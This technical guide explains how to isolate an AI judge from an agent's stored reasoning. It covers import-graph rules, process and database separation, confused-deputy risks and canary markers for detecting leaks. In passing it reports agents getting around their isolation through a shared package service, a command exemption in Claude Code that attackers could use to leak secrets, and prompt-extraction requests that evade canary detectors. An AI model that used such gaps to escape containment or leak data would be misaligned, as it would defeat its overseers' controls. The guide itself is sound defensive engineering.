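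| Chain of imports | Deny-list, direct | Deny-list, whole chain | Allow-list, direct | Allow-list, whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge → store | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| judge → shared → store | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| judge → new cache | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| judge → shared → new cache | missed | missed | missed | caught |

An allow-list that covers whole chains is therefore the safest of the four when a new folder appears, but it also takes the most upkeep. Engineers have to list the package that the judge uses to contact its language model, along with any other packages that package needs. They also have to list any built-in module that the shared code uses, such as `fs`, which programs use to read and write files. Once `fs` is on the list, the judge may import it too, so it makes sense to add a separate rule that forbids direct imports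 of `fs` from `src/judge`. If programmers have to extend the list every week, reviewers may start to approve additions without much thought. The deny-list for the store is still worth keeping, because it keeps the store off limits even if somebody carelessly adds all of `src` to the allowed folders.

A team might also add a new folder on the judge's side, such as `src/judge-v2` for a second judge. None of these rules would apply to it, because its path doesn't match `^src/judge/`. An example in Vercel's documentation has the same weakness. Its rule against importing secrets is restricted to two parts of a project, `dashboard` and `marketing-site`. The restriction is optional, but with it, a third part of the project would be unprotected until somebody added it to the rule.

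The engineers can avoid this by listing who may import the store, and forbidding everyone else:

```js
{
  name: "store-only-from-agent",
  severity: "error",
  from: { pathNot: "^src/(agent|reasoning-store)/" },
  to: { path: "^src/reasoning-store/" },
}
```

This rule covers `src/judge-v2` as soon as that directory is created. It also catches the faulty logger without searching for chains, because `src/shared` is not on the list. It misses the chain from the judge through the agent's code to the store, because the agent is allowed to import the store. The `reachable` rule is therefore still necessary.

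dependency-cruiser also has a separate `allowed` section for the project as a whole. Every import must match at least one entry there, and the tool reports any that does not. This covers new folders on both sides, but the engineers have to describe all the permitted imports in the project, including many that have nothing to do with the judge.

The default settings are more convenient but less safe than the alternatives. In dependency-cruiser, an import outside the `allowed` section produces only a warning unless the engineers set `allowedSeverity` to `"error"`. Early documentation of dependency-cruiser gives `"warn"` as the default for forbidden imports too. If a team omits the severity, the build can therefore succeed even when the rule is correct and the tool reports a violation. SonarSource, which makes tools that inspect code, lets engineers choose between `deny` and `exclusive-allow`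 for its architecture rules. According to its *Configuring the architecture analysis*, a rule that specifies neither is a `deny` rule.

### Settings that weaken the rule without removing it

Several other settings can leave the rule in place but stop it from working.

#### Severity and exit codes

A command's exit code is a number that shows the build server whether the command succeeded, with zero meaning success. When a rule with severity `"error"` is broken, dependency-cruiser returns a nonzero code in only some of its output formats. If somebody switches to a more readable format, the build may no longer fail on a forbidden import. The same happens if a script runs the tool and ignores the exit code, or if the severity is `"ignore"`. The engineers should set `"error"` explicitly, choose a format that returns a nonzero code, and then confirm that a forbidden import stops the build.

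Versions of dependency-cruiser before 13 also needed the `--config` option to find the rule file. Without it, the tool applied no rules, and the result looked much like a run that found no violations.

#### Folders left out of the graph

The setting `exclude` removes matching files from the graph. If it matches `src/shared`, perhaps because somebody wanted to silence unrelated warnings there, the chain through the logger disappears. `doNotFollow` keeps the logger in the graph but ignores its imports, which also breaks the chain. `includeOnly` drops everything outside the folders it names, and `maxDepth` limits how far the tool follows imports.

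Many projects configure the tool not to follow `node_modules`, the folder for installed packages, because it can contain thousands of files. Skipping the folder is reasonable for public packages, which have no reason to import the team's store. It is riskier when a company distributes its internal code as packages, because one of those might import the store. Vercel's rule can search the folder too, using the `traverseNodeModules` option. In dependency-cruiser, the team can restrict `doNotFollow` to packages from outside the company.

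Some tests of the judge have to open the store, for instance to change its contents between two runs, so the engineers may want to exempt them. If they put test files under `exclude`, the check will miss a chain of imports from the judge through a test helper to the store. Adding `pathNot: "\\.test\\.ts$"` to the `from` part of the rule works better. Test files then no longer count as starting points, but the search still passes through them when it starts from the judge's ordinary code.

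#### Imports that the tool cannot resolve

TypeScript projects often define short names for folders, so that a programmer can write `@store/read` instead of a long relative path. If dependency-cruiser does not know the short name, it can't connect the import to a file in `src/reasoning-store`, and the rule does not match. The setting `tsConfig` points the tool to the TypeScript project file that defines these names. A second rule turns any remaining unresolved import into an error:

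```js
{
  name: "no-unresolved-imports",
  severity: "error",
  from: {},
  to: { couldNotResolve: true },
}
```

The empty `from` matches every file. This rule can be annoying, because it also fails the build over a missing file that has nothing to do with the store. But without it, the engineers can't tell whether an unresolved import leads to the store.

Programmers can also rename `require`, JavaScript's older import function, by writing `const want = require`. dependency-cruiser recognises imports through `want` only if the engineers list that name under `exoticRequireStrings`, so it is simpler to ban renaming `require`.

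Symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, cause a related problem. Suppose `src/judge/helper.ts` links to a file in the store. By default the tool uses the file's real location, so the rule applies. With `preserveSymlinks` set to true, the tool treats the file as part of the judge's code.

#### Imports used only for types

A TypeScript file may import something only to describe the shape of its data. The compiler normally removes such an import when it produces JavaScript, so nothing from the other file reaches the running program. Since version 2.13.0, dependency-cruiser has ignored these imports, and imports the code never uses, unless engineers set `tsPreCompilationDeps` to true.

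The default is less dangerous than the other weak settings because a type contains no reasoning. Still, it is not always obvious whether an import survives compilation. In an example from the TypeScript documentation, a file re-exports `Car` from another file. The compiler can keep that line if `Car` is a class but should remove it if `Car` is only a type. Telling which it is requires checking the other file, and not every compiler can do that. Turning the setting on avoids this problem because the tool then counts imports whether or not they survive.

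A `reachable` rule occasionally flags a harmless type import. Engineers can't make it ignore type imports, because the schema lets it select files only by path, but they can move the type into `src/shared`, where the judge's code may use it.

A team should also pin its version of dependency-cruiser and read the new report carefully when it upgrades, because a new version can change what the rules report. Version 16 detects type-only imports and short folder names more precisely, and according to its release notes, some rules might start to report problems that earlier versions missed.

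#### Recorded exceptions

A team that adds import rules to an old project may find hundreds of existing violations. The tool dependency-cruiser can save these to a baseline file of known violations, so the team can deal with new violations first and fix the old ones gradually. Each entry can include a comment explaining the exception.

Old baseline entries can hide new mistakes. Suppose the baseline contains the import from `judge/score.ts` to `reasoning-store/read.ts`, and a programmer removes the import but leaves the entry. If somebody adds the same import again a year later, the tool treats it as a known violation. godep-cruiser reports entries that no longer match any violation as "stale" so that the team can delete them. For the judge, the safest policy is to allow no exceptions. A short script can enforce this by failing the build if the baseline names any rule that protects the store.

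#### A rule file that anyone can change

None of the settings above will help if someone can edit the rule file in the same change that breaks the rule, which is often possible. For example, a programmer whose build fails may set the severity to `"warn"`, intending to change it back later, and forget.

Many code-hosting services can require approval from particular people before a change to certain files takes effect. For this check, the protected files should include:

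- the rule file, and any other rule file that it builds on through the setting `extends`
- the baseline of known violations
- the TypeScript project file that defines short folder names
- the script that runs the tool, and the file that fixes its version

The build server can also take the rule file from the main version of the code and ignore the copy in the proposed change. An edit to the rules then takes effect only after somebody has approved it, so it can't allow a forbidden import in the same change.

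### Similar rules in other tools and languages

The tools for other languages differ mainly in whether they follow chains and in how they stop a build.

ArchUnit checks rules about the structure of Java programs. It works with any test framework that runs Java code, so a team can write its import rule as an ordinary test instead of running a separate command with its own exit code. A violation then stops the build, as any failed test would. For Python, import-linter has "forbidden" contracts, which cover indirect imports by default.

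Some tools work on whole packages or projects instead of files. Turborepo, which builds JavaScript projects made of several packages, lets engineers tag packages and use the tags to restrict which packages may depend on which. These restrictions also apply to dependencies of dependencies, so they would catch the chain through the logger if the judge, the logger and the store were separate packages. Engineers can place the restriction on the store's package by listing which packages may or may not import it. Nx, another tool for large JavaScript projects, also uses tags to set boundaries between projects.

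Go and the build system Bazel enforce import restrictions during the build. A Go program won't build if code outside a certain folder imports a package from that folder's `internal` subfolder. If the store were in `agent/internal/store`, only code under `agent` could import it. In Bazel, each unit of code has a visibility setting that lists which other code may depend on it. Both restrictions resemble the rule `store-only-from-agent` above, and the faulty logger would fail to build under either. An engineer can't turn them into warnings by choosing a different report format.

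Go's and Bazel's import rules apply only to direct imports. If the agent's code contains a public function that returns the reasoning, the judge may import the agent's code and call that function. A team using either tool would still need to check whole chains of imports or ban the judge from importing the agent's code.

For the TypeScript service, dependency-cruiser with `reachable` is enough if the engineers also fix the settings described above. Splitting the service into packages would make the boundaries clearer but would be hard to justify for four small folders.

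### What a passing check establishes

dependency-cruiser works from the text of the source files. It cannot follow an import whose path the program computes while it is running, and it does not see the agent's code pass the judge an object that can read the store. It also examines only the files that the engineers told it to examine. A passing check establishes that, among those files, there is no static import path that the tool could resolve, direct or indirect, from `src/judge` to `src/reasoning-store`.

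## Which routes to the store remain while the program runs, and what closes them?

A running program can receive objects that its source files never import. In the following version of the service, every import rule passes and the judge still reads the store. The agent's reasoning is in one table of a PostgreSQL database, and the judge saves its verdicts in another table of the same database. The start-up code sets up one database connection and passes it to both programs:

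```ts
// src/main.ts
import { Pool } from "pg";
import { startAgent } from "./agent/start";
import { Judge } from "./judge/judge";

const db = new Pool();
startAgent(db);
const judge = new Judge(db);

// src/judge/judge.ts
import type { Database } from "../shared/database";

export class Judge {
  constructor(private db: Database) {}

  history(runId: string) {
    return this.db.query(
      "SELECT * FROM reasoning WHERE run_id = $1", [runId]);
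  }
}
```

`pg` is a public package for using PostgreSQL, and `Database` is a type in `src/shared` that describes any object with a `query` method. This arrangement is dependency injection, in which a component receives the objects it needs instead of importing or creating them. It is usually good practice because a test can then pass the judge a fake database, but here it gives the judge an object it can use to query the store.

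The import graph cannot show this, because its nodes are files and the connection is an object that exists only once the program has started. The graph has an arrow from `main.ts` to `judge.ts` but none in the other direction, so a search that starts in `src/judge` visits only `judge.ts` and `shared/database.ts`. `main.ts` breaks no rule either, because it imports the agent's code and not the store's. Even a tool that followed objects would have difficulty, because the judge uses the same `query` method to save verdicts and to read reasoning, and only the text of the query differs.

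### What a program can reach depends on what it receives

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a dissertation on combining programs that don't fully trust each other, describes a design in which this kind of access is easier to trace. In his object-capability model, a reference to an object both identifies the object and gives permission to use it. A program can use only the references it holds. If B is one object and C another, B can come to hold a reference to C in four ways:

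- Initial conditions: B already has the reference when the analysis begins.
- Parenthood: B creates C.
- Endowment: the program that creates B already has a reference to C and supplies it at that moment.
- Introduction: a program with references to both B and C sends B a message containing the reference to C.

The judge got its database connection by endowment. Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". In a system that follows these rules, an engineer could find out what the judge can reach by reading the code that creates it and the code that sends it messages, then checking what each object the judge receives can do.

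JavaScript doesn't follow the model closely enough for that to be sufficient. The model forbids variables that unrelated parts of a program can all change, because objects could use them to interact without holding references to each other. Miller also warns about "magic names", which a system connects to resources that the program's creator did not supply. Node.js, the software that runs the example service, has several. Any code can import `fs` to open files, read passwords from `process.env`, or call `fetch` to use the network. The start-up code can't keep these from the judge just by not passing them to it.

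That leaves at least six other routes to the store:

- Computed imports. The judge's code can build a path as it runs, as in `import(folder + "/read")`, and so load a module that the import checker never connected to it.
- Global objects. If the agent's code attaches the store to `globalThis`, an object that all code in the process shares, the judge can use it. A module in `src/shared` that keeps recent runs in a variable has the same effect, although the judge may import that module.
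- Environment variables and passwords. `new Pool()` takes the database's address and password from environment variables, and the judge could open a connection of its own in the same way.
- Readable files. The store's folder may be open to the judge's account, as may a backup or an export that somebody made for analysis.
- Internal network services. A web page on which staff browse past runs may answer any request from inside the company's network without asking for a password.
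- Shared logs and traces. A trace records the steps a program took to handle a request, often with full inputs and outputs. Traces of the agent are therefore likely to contain its reasoning.

### Asking another program to fetch the data

A judge with none of these routes may still be able to reach the store by sending a request to a program that has one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this kind of indirect access caused damage at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the computer to run, had permission to write files in a folder called SYSX so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in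 SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the user did not, and it could not specify that it meant to use the user's permission for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of permission. The rules for opening a file had also become complicated, and Hardy's last written version contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. In his solution, the user hands the compiler a capability, a reference that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it, so the compiler never combines a name from one party with a permission from another.

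In the example, the engineers would make the equivalent mistake with a read if they took away the judge's connection but let it request a run by number from the agent's program. The function `getRun(id)` would open the store with the agent's permissions and return the whole record, including the reasoning. The engineers can avoid this by sending the judge the task and the answer instead of a number to look up. If the judge does need to look things up, `getRun` can query the store with the judge's permissions.

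Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes whatever a program can bring about through other code. A judge that can call `getRun` has authority to read the store but not permission, so a list of who may open the store would miss this judge. Forbidding every chain of messages from the store to the judge would be too strict because, like Denning's flow rule, it would also block the agent's answers. Engineers therefore have to examine what the code along each chain does. They have less code to examine if one short function builds everything the judge receives.

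### Five ways to close the routes

The measures below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and engineers can combine them. Most of the later ones depend less on the judge's own code working as intended.

| Measure | What enforces it | What the engineers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow input type | The TypeScript compiler and the function that builds the input | All the code in the shared process |
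| Separate process and account | The operating system | The operating system, its administrators and the program that starts the judge |
| Database role with no grant on the store | The database server | The server, its administrators and whoever grants permissions |
| File and network limits | Node.js, or the operating system in the case of a container | The configuration, and with Node.js also the judge's code |
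| Separate machine or service | The network's firewall and the store's own login check | The network's administrators and every service that both machines use |

#### A narrow input type

If the judge takes only a `JudgeInput`, the type with a task and an answer, and its caller saves the verdict, it doesn't need a database connection at all:

```ts
const passed = await judge({ task: run.task, answer: run.answer });
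await saveVerdict(run.id, passed);
```

The call builds a new object with exactly two fields, so it passes nothing else from `run`. If the judge has to save its own verdicts, the start-up code can pass it the function `saveVerdict` instead of the connection. The judge can call this function, which uses the connection internally, but cannot get the connection out of it. Marking the connection `private`, as in the first example, protects it much less because that keyword has no effect while the program runs.

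Both fields are plain text, which in Miller's model provides information but no access. In Node.js, text can still give access if it contains a password or the path to a readable file. The input should therefore contain the answer itself, not the path to a file that holds it.

This measure takes only a few lines of code and removes the handle that the start-up code supplied. It leaves the other six routes open because the judge still shares a process with the agent.

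#### A separate process and account

Once the judge runs in its own process, the operating system keeps its memory separate from the agent's, so it can no longer reach the agent's global objects or the variables in the agent's copy of `src/shared`. The engineers can also leave `src/reasoning-store` out of the files they install for the judge, so a computed import cannot load it.

The judge also needs its own account, because under the agent's account it could still open the store's files. The engineers should make the agent's account the owner of the store's folder and remove every other account's permission to read it. The judge must not run as the superuser (the administrator account), because ordinary file permissions don't apply to that account.

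The judge may also inherit access to the store from the process that starts it. On Unix-like systems, a process refers to an open file by a number called a file descriptor. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that a process can't gain access to a new file by guessing a number. But it can inherit descriptors from the process that started it or receive them from another process, and these work even if its own account could not have opened the files. Environment variables also pass to a new process by default, so if the agent's program starts the judge, the judge may receive the database password even though it runs under a new account. It is safer for the operators to start the judge as a separate service with only the variables it needs.

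#### A database role with no grant on the store

A role is an account inside the database. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, only the owner of a new table or a superuser can normally use it until somebody grants access to another role. PostgreSQL also grants nothing on tables by default to PUBLIC, which stands for all roles. The engineers therefore don't have to forbid the judge from reading the reasoning. They create a role for it and grant only what it needs:

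```sql
CREATE ROLE judge LOGIN;
GRANT INSERT ON verdicts TO judge;
```

If the judge logs in with this role, the query in the first example fails with a permission error, no matter which file contains it or how the judge got its connection. The role is therefore the most direct protection for a store that is a database table.

This protection fails if every program in the service logs in with the role that created the tables, which is the easiest way to set up a small project. That role owns the reasoning table and can read it without any grant. The protection also fails if somebody grants the judge's role access to all tables to get rid of an unrelated error. A view, which is a saved query that programs can read like a table, can expose the reasoning too. PostgreSQL normally reads the tables behind a view with the permissions of the view's owner. If the judge may read a view that includes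 the reasoning, the view acts as a confused deputy and gives the judge data it couldn't read from the table directly.

#### File and network limits

Node.js can restrict a process when it starts:

```
node --permission --allow-fs-read=/srv/judge --allow-net /srv/judge/main.js
```

With `--permission`, the judge cannot use the `fs` module, the network or other processes unless another flag allows it. This judge may read its own folder and use the network, which it needs to contact its language model. The Node.js documentation page *Permissions* describes `--allow-net` as a switch for all network access. The judge could therefore still contact the database or an internal web page.

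The documentation compares the feature to a seat belt. It protects trusted code from its own mistakes and offers no guarantee against malicious code. Some of its details could also surprise a careful engineer:

- Node.js ignores whatever follows a `*` in a path. Setting `--allow-fs-read=/srv/runs/*-answer.txt` opens everything in `/srv/runs`, including any files of reasoning.
- A program can give up a permission after it has started, but its open files and connections stay open. If the judge has already connected to the database, dropping its network permission does not disconnect it.
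- The flag `--env-file` loads environment variables before the limits take effect. A password in that file reaches the judge even if the judge may not read the file.
- The limits on files may not cover Node's built-in module for SQLite, a database that keeps its data in an ordinary file. If the store is such a file, the engineers should rely on the permissions of the judge's account.
- The flag `--permission-audit`, used alone, reports what the limits would have blocked but blocks nothing. It is useful for finding out what the judge needs, but someone has to remember to replace it with `--permission` afterwards.

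Node.js also advises developers who want to contain untrusted code to run it under a separate operating-system account or use the operating system's other isolation mechanisms.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system and network. The engineers can make only the judge's folder visible inside it, and allow connections only to the language model and the service that supplies the tasks. The operating system applies these limits even if the judge's code never checks them. Mistakes are usually in the configuration, for example when somebody makes a whole parent folder visible to give the judge one file it needs.

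Engineers should also decide what happens when the limits aren't available. OpenParallax, a small project for running AI agents, uses the operating system's restrictions to confine its agent process. On an unsupported system, the agent starts without them and logs that they are missing. On Windows, the restrictions stop the agent from starting other processes but don't limit its use of files or the network. That may be a fair compromise for software that has to run on many people's computers. A judge runs on machines its operators choose, so it can be designed not to start without the limits.

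#### A separate machine or service

When the judge runs on its own machine, it receives tasks and returns verdicts over the network. It shares no memory or local files with the agent, and a firewall can block its connections to the store. If the store also requires a password that the judge's machine doesn't have, a mistake in the firewall's rules won't by itself expose the reasoning.

The remaining danger is in services that both machines use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the OpenAI case, in which agents got around their isolation, partly to a shared service that supplied software packages. The agents had no direct internet connection, but the service could make outside requests on their behalf, much like Hardy's compiler. It also kept data that the agents could change, so runs that were supposed to be isolated could communicate through it. The engineers should examine every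 service the judge shares with the agent, such as a cache or a log collector, and give the judge its own copy where they can.

In the example service, a separate account and a database role with no grant on the store close the most likely routes. A container with a restricted network blocks access to the internal web pages. The judge also shouldn't have permission to read the agent's logs and traces. A separate machine seems excessive for a judge that only reads two texts, but is easier to justify if the judge can run commands that a language model writes.

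### How OpenSSH separated its privileges

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers over a network, is an example of the work such a separation takes in practice. The server needs special privileges throughout a session, for instance to use the private key that proves its identity. It also has to process data from strangers before they log in, and a programming error in the code that does this could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

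Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the server into a privileged parent process and an unprivileged child. (They call the parent the "monitor", although it is the process that holds the secrets.) Before a user has logged in, the arrangement works like this:

1. The parent starts the child, which makes an empty, read-only folder the root of its file system and switches to an otherwise unused account. It can now open none of the machine's ordinary files.
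2. The child handles all the data that arrives over the network.
3. When the child needs something that requires privileges, it sends a request to the parent through a private channel.
4. The parent looks the request up in a short table of those it currently permits. If the request is valid, the parent does the work and returns the result. If not, the parent shuts down.

The server proves its identity by signing a value with its private key. The child can send the value and receive the signature, but it cannot ask for the key, and it may request only one signature before login. The table also changes as the login proceeds, so the child cannot ask the parent to check a password until it has submitted a valid user name.

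Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000 to introduce privilege separation. Roughly two thirds of the code, counting the libraries that OpenSSH uses, then ran without privileges. They roughly estimate that, if errors are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of them could no longer give an attacker extra privileges. The change would have contained several known flaws, including one in a third-party compression library that no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with the separation and 0.767 seconds without it. OpenSSH's documentation later described the separation as mandatory.

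The judge corresponds to the child, and a small program on the agent's side corresponds to the parent. The table would contain only two requests, one to get the next task and answer and one to save a verdict. The OpenSSH child needs signatures that the parent computes from the secret key, but the judge needs nothing computed from the reasoning, so neither request has to access the store. A third request such as `getRun` would undo much of this isolation, so engineers should review additions to the table as carefully as changes to file permissions.

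The design doesn't close every route. Provos and colleagues note that the child can still connect to other services on the local network and may benefit from any that accept requests based on where they come from. In the example, the web page for browsing past runs is such a service.

### A judge that can call tools

If the judge is a language model with tools, every tool is a handle, along with everything the tool itself can reach. Many tools run outside the judge's process, under an account of their own. The judge's account may have no access to the store while its search tool has plenty. The engineers therefore have to list the files, roles and network addresses available to each tool, and narrow the tool where necessary:

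| Tool | What the judge can reach through it | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Run any command | Every file, password and address available to the process that runs the command | Run the agent's submitted program in an otherwise empty container |
| Query the database | Every table that the tool's role may read | Look up the scoring instructions for the current task |
| Search past runs | Everything in the search index | Search an index that contains only tasks and answers |

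A search index, or retrieval index, is easy to overlook because it contains a copy of the data. An index built from complete run records contains the reasoning, and permissions on the original table do not protect the copy. Some judges don't have to call a search tool, because the surrounding program searches the index automatically and adds the results to the prompt.

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the tools an agent can call from the actions it has permission to take, and stress that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it to somebody else. So even if the judge is allowed to call the search tool, the tool has to check each document against the judge's permissions before returning it.

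Several of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey keep passwords with an intermediary, so the agent never sees them. This prevents the judge from leaking a password or using it elsewhere, but it doesn't protect the store if the intermediary will fetch the reasoning on request. The intermediary must also restrict which operations it performs. SUDP, a system Zhou and Zhang describe, ties the user's approval to a description of a particular operation, and the intermediary performs only the operation that matches.

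OpenParallax applies a similar division to every action. The process that runs the language model can only propose a tool call, and a separate process decides whether to carry it out. The second process resembles the parent in OpenSSH, but it may have to evaluate a much wider variety of requests.

Christodorescu and colleagues recommend using fixed, predictable checks to make that decision where possible. They argue that if another language model made it and correctly refused 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker could exploit the remaining 1%. They also warn that checking only tool calls can leave gaps, because a call may not reveal everything it will do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data elsewhere, but mistakenly exempted a common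 network-testing command, which attackers could use to leak secrets. For a judge that can run commands, limits on the files and addresses available to the process are more dependable than a list of commands that seem safe.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failures at OpenAI to incomplete protection. It argues that they don't prove containment is impossible, despite some people's objection that a capable enough model will find a weakness in any system meant to contain it. It concedes that complete protection is hard to build, particularly around large, general-purpose services. That difficulty matters for a judge with a command line and a network connection, but a judge that only compares an answer with a task may need no tools, in which case the engineers can remove them.

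Even a judge with tools is easier to restrict than most agents, because it does the same job every time. Before it first runs, its engineers can list the few files, tables and addresses it needs, and they can have someone review any later request for more. A general-purpose agent's needs change with each user request, and turning those requests into precise permissions is still an unsolved research problem.

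## How does a planted marker show that stored data reached the judge?

Import rules and run-time separation close the routes to the store that engineers have thought of. A canary planted in the protected data can also reveal a leak through a route nobody thought of, because engineers search for the canary in everything the judge received.

### The procedure

For the example service, the check has six steps:

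1. Generate a random canary for each protected field of each run, and save it in a register with the run's number and the field's name.
2. Plant the canary in the text of that field.
3. Run the service on ordinary tasks.
4. Record the judge's complete input, after the last piece of code has added to it.
5. Search the record for every canary in the register.
6. Fail the build if there is a match or, in the live service, raise an alarm.

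In simplified code:

```ts
// src/agent/mark.ts: runs as soon as the model returns some reasoning
function mark(text, runId, field) {
  const canary = randomBytes(16).toString("hex");
  register.add({ canary, runId, field });
  return canary + splitEvery(text, 500).join(canary) + canary;
}

// src/judge/send.ts: the only code that contacts the judge's model
async function send(request) {
  const body = JSON.stringify(request);
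  await inputLog.append(body);
  return fetch(MODEL_URL, { method: "POST", body });
}

// scripts/check-log.ts: runs after the tests
for (const body of inputLog)
  for (const { canary, runId, field } of register)
    if (body.includes(canary))
      fail(`${field} of run ${runId} reached the judge`);
```

`randomBytes(16)` returns 128 random bits, which `toString("hex")` writes as 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, all equally likely. If the register holds k canaries and the record has N places where a string could start, the probability that any canary matches unrelated text is at most

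kN / 2¹²⁸.

For a million canaries and a record of 10¹⁵ characters, the chance of an accidental match is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so engineers can ignore it. A marker of four hexadecimal digits would be too short because it has only 65,536 possible values. A log containing a million unrelated four-digit codes would include it about 15 times by chance.

A leak may copy only an excerpt of the text, so the function `mark` puts the canary at both ends and after every 500 characters. If a canary has c characters and the stretches between canaries have at most g, the longest excerpt without a complete canary has g + 2c − 2 characters. It runs from the second character of one canary to the second-last character of the next. With g = 500 and c = 32, any unbroken excerpt of at least 563 characters contains a whole canary.

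Putting a different canary in each field shows which field leaked. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, instead uses the same token in its public files and its unpublished test questions. A model that reproduces the token may have learned it from the public files. The match points to a leak of the private questions only if the model's developers never had access to the public files.

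The script should also fail if the register or the record is empty, because a search of an empty file never finds anything.

### Planting the canary early enough

A canary added when data enters the store cannot reveal an earlier leak. Twitter had such a leak in 2018. The company normally stored each password only as a hash, a scrambled form that conceals the original. *Twitter urges users to change 'unmasked' passwords* (2018) reports that a bug wrote passwords to an internal log before hashing was complete. Twitter fixed the bug and, according to Krebs on Security (2018), found no sign of a breach or misuse. It still urged its more than 300 million users to change their passwords.

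A canary in Twitter's password database would not have shown up in that log, because the system logged passwords before they reached the database. The engineers could have found the leak by giving a test account a random password and searching the logs for it.

The example service can leak in the same way. When a programmer calls `requestScore(run)` with an extra field that holds the reasoning, the reasoning goes directly from the agent's memory to the judge, and no code reads the store. The agent's program should therefore call `mark` as soon as the language model returns reasoning, before any other code saves it, logs it or passes it on.

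The canary also has to be in the reasoning text itself. If it is in a separate database column, a query that copies only the reasoning will miss it. Any other field computed from the reasoning, such as a summary or a list of failed attempts, needs its own canary, because a model that writes a summary will probably omit the original one.

### What to record and search

The function `send` records `body`, the exact text sent to the judge's language model. If the engineers recorded only the task and the answer at some earlier point, the record would omit any reasoning that the request also contained. It would also miss earlier messages or retrieved passages that a library might add just before the request is sent.

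Even `body` can be incomplete, because some requests refer to an uploaded file or an earlier conversation by number, and the company hosting the model inserts the text. The engineers then have to record that text too, or forbid such references.

The reasoning can reach the judge in several ways besides the first prompt:

| Place to search | How the reasoning could get there |
|---|---|
| Tool results | The judge's search tool returns a complete run record |
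| Retrieved passages | The search index includes the agent's notes |
| Error messages | A function quotes the text that it failed to process |
| Caches | The judge reuses a prompt that an older, faulty version of its code assembled |
| Traces | The judge opens a trace to see which version of the agent ran, and the trace includes the agent's prompts |

Tool results and retrieved passages go to the model in a later request, so `send` records them as long as every request passes through it. Engineers need to search caches and traces separately, because the judge's program may read them without sending the text to the model. A canary in a trace that the judge can open but has never opened shows that stored data could reach the judge, but not that it has.

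El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, list seven channels through which private data can leak from a group of cooperating AI agents: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. They tested five language models on 1,000 scenarios, such as scheduling a patient's appointment without passing on the diagnosis, and measured leaks through final outputs, messages and shared memory. When several agents worked together, 27.2% of runs leaked data in the final output, and 68.9% leaked it through at least one of the three measured channels. Searching only the final outputs would have missed the leak in 41.7% of runs.

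The judge's output is even less informative, because a one-word verdict such as "fail" can't contain a canary. The judge could read all of the reasoning and mark the answer down because of it without leaving any trace in the verdict. A judge that explains its verdict is more likely to summarise the reasoning than to quote it, so the canary would probably be missing from the explanation too.

Language models can also leave out a canary while repeating the text around it. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) studied canaries in system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. They collected 11,000 requests that reliably induced a model to reveal its instructions. Two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, put a canary before the instructions and search the model's answers for it, but neither detected more than 1% of the leaks from any type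 of request. Moving Vigil's canary to the middle of the instructions did not help. When Gakh and Bahsi added a line to Rebuff's version of the prompt telling the model to include the canary if anyone asked for its instructions, the detection rate rose to between 41% and 94%, depending on the type of request.

Searching the judge's input mostly avoids this problem, because ordinary code assembles that input and copies a string whether or not it belongs there.

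### What an exact search misses

The test `body.includes(canary)` finds only a complete, unchanged copy of the canary.

| What happens to the text | Example | Can a better search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding or escaping | A library converts an attached file to base64, a way of writing any data in 64 common characters | Yes, if it decodes the text |
| Truncation | A preview shows 80 characters from the middle of a reasoning step | Only if part of a canary remains |
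| Splitting | One message ends with the first 20 digits of the canary, and the next begins with the other 12 | Yes, if it joins the messages |
| Redaction | A filter deletes long random strings because they look like passwords, but leaves the reasoning | No |
| Paraphrase | Another model reports that "the agent seems to have guessed" | No |
| No canary | The record is older than the canary check | No |

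Building the canary from hexadecimal digits prevents some of these failures, because web addresses and common text formats escape characters such as quotation marks and ampersands but leave hexadecimal digits unchanged. Base64 encoding does change them. It converts three bytes at a time, so the canary can take three forms depending on where it falls in the text. The script can search for all three, or decode every long stretch of base64 and search the result. It also has to unpack any compressed data.

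*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find canaries that are split across two pieces of text. Its defence, CanaryRAG, protects private documents that a language model consults to answer questions. It plants canaries in the retrieved passages and searches for them as the model produces its answer piece by piece. Each search joins the newest piece to the one before it, so it finds a canary that straddles the boundary, provided the pieces are at least as long as the canary. The script for the judge can similarly join the text of successive messages from the same run.

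For canaries with small changes, *AgentFairBench* uses a search in two stages. The first ignores differences between capital and small letters and treats several spaces in a row as one. The second slides a window along the text and calculates the similarity

1 − d/m,

where d is the smallest number of characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the text in the window into the token, and m is the length of the longer of the two. A similarity of at least 0.85 counts as a match, which allows about four changes to the 28-character token.

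With the same threshold, a 32-digit canary could have up to four wrong digits and still match. About 1.8 billion strings meet that condition, a negligible share of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings. This tolerance is mainly useful where a language model has retyped the text, since ordinary code rarely miscopies a few characters.

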